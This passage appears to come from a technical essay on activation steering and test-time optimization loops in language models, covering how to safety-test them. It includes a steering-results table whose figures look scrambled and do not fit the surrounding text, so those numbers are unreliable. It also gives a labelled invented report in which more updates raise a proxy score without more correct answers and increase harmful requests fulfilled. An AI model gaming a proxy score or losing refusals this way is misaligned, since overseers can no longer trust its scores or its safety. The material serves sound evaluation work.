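| Steering strength | GSM8K, free-form | MATH-500, free-form | MATH-500, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 91.0% | 76.0% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 91.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.1 | 76.0% | 90.5% | 66.5% |
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 86.5% | 91.0% | 67.5% |

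At strength 0 the program adds nothing to the activations, yet accuracy on MATH-500 is 91.0%, so the vector can't have caused the gain. The runs at strength 0.3 on MATH-500 resemble plain chain-of-thought in accuracy and running time, while the other three differ sharply. Some other setting, such as the prompt or the answer extraction method, probably changed between runs. Egbuna and colleagues report lower accuracy than plain chain-of-thought with Llama-3.1-8B on free-form MATH-500 problems (44.8% compared with 52.0%).

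*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* provides better evidence that a fixed vector can improve reasoning. Its trained vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning. The safety argument for a fixed vector doesn't depend on accuracy. A fixed vector can still weaken refusal, as the JSON vector did, but a developer can measure this before release and reject the vector. The user's text also doesn't affect how the program computes the vector.

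### Testing the system with the loop running

If a provider keeps the optimization loop, a safety test of the frozen model covers only part of the product. Testers need to run the model with the loop on, using the released version's scorer and stopping rule. They should vary the number of updates and include more than the product allows, because a result at one setting can't show whether a few more updates would lower quality.

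The judge in these tests should be one that the loop has never optimized against, preferably an answer key or human graders rather than a second reward model from the same family. Even an independent judge becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting the loop until it scores well, because they are then optimizing for that judge's ratings too.

For every request, the program should also log how much the score rose and how far the activations moved. No measure of distance is fully satisfactory, but even a rough one shows whether a request has taken the loop beyond the tested range.

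All numbers in the following example report are invented. A company plans to allow ten updates per question. It tests the optimization loop on 500 mathematics questions with known answers and 400 harmful requests. The report gives distance as a percentage of the typical distance between two ordinary activations.

| Updates | Average proxy score | Correct answers (of 500) | Right answers that became wrong | Harmful requests fulfilled (of 400) | Distance moved |
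|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 350 | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 362 | 6 | 9 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 371 | 11 | 14 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 368 | 27 | 30 | 14% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 341 | 58 | 52 | 35% |
| Random move | 0.62 | 347 | 9 | 10 | 14% |

A company that checked only accuracy at ten updates would release the product despite the problems shown in the full table. Accuracy improves from 70.0% to 73.6%, but going from three updates to ten raises the score without producing more correct answers, and more than twice as many right answers become wrong. The number of harmful requests fulfilled rises from 8 without the loop to 30 with ten updates, an increase that a test of the frozen model would have missed.

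The random move covers the same distance as ten updates but does much less harm, so distance alone doesn't explain the damage. The table doesn't show whether the cause is a flawed score or an adversarial direction. The company would have to repeat the test with a more accurate scorer to find out.

Based on these results, the company should allow at most three updates. It should also test more harmful requests first, because the increase from 8 to 14 could be due to chance. After release, the program could return the unaltered model's answer whenever an activation moves by more than 5%. It could also run the perplexity detector that Antonelli and colleagues designed for weight updates, although that detector missed attacks that built up gradually over a conversation.
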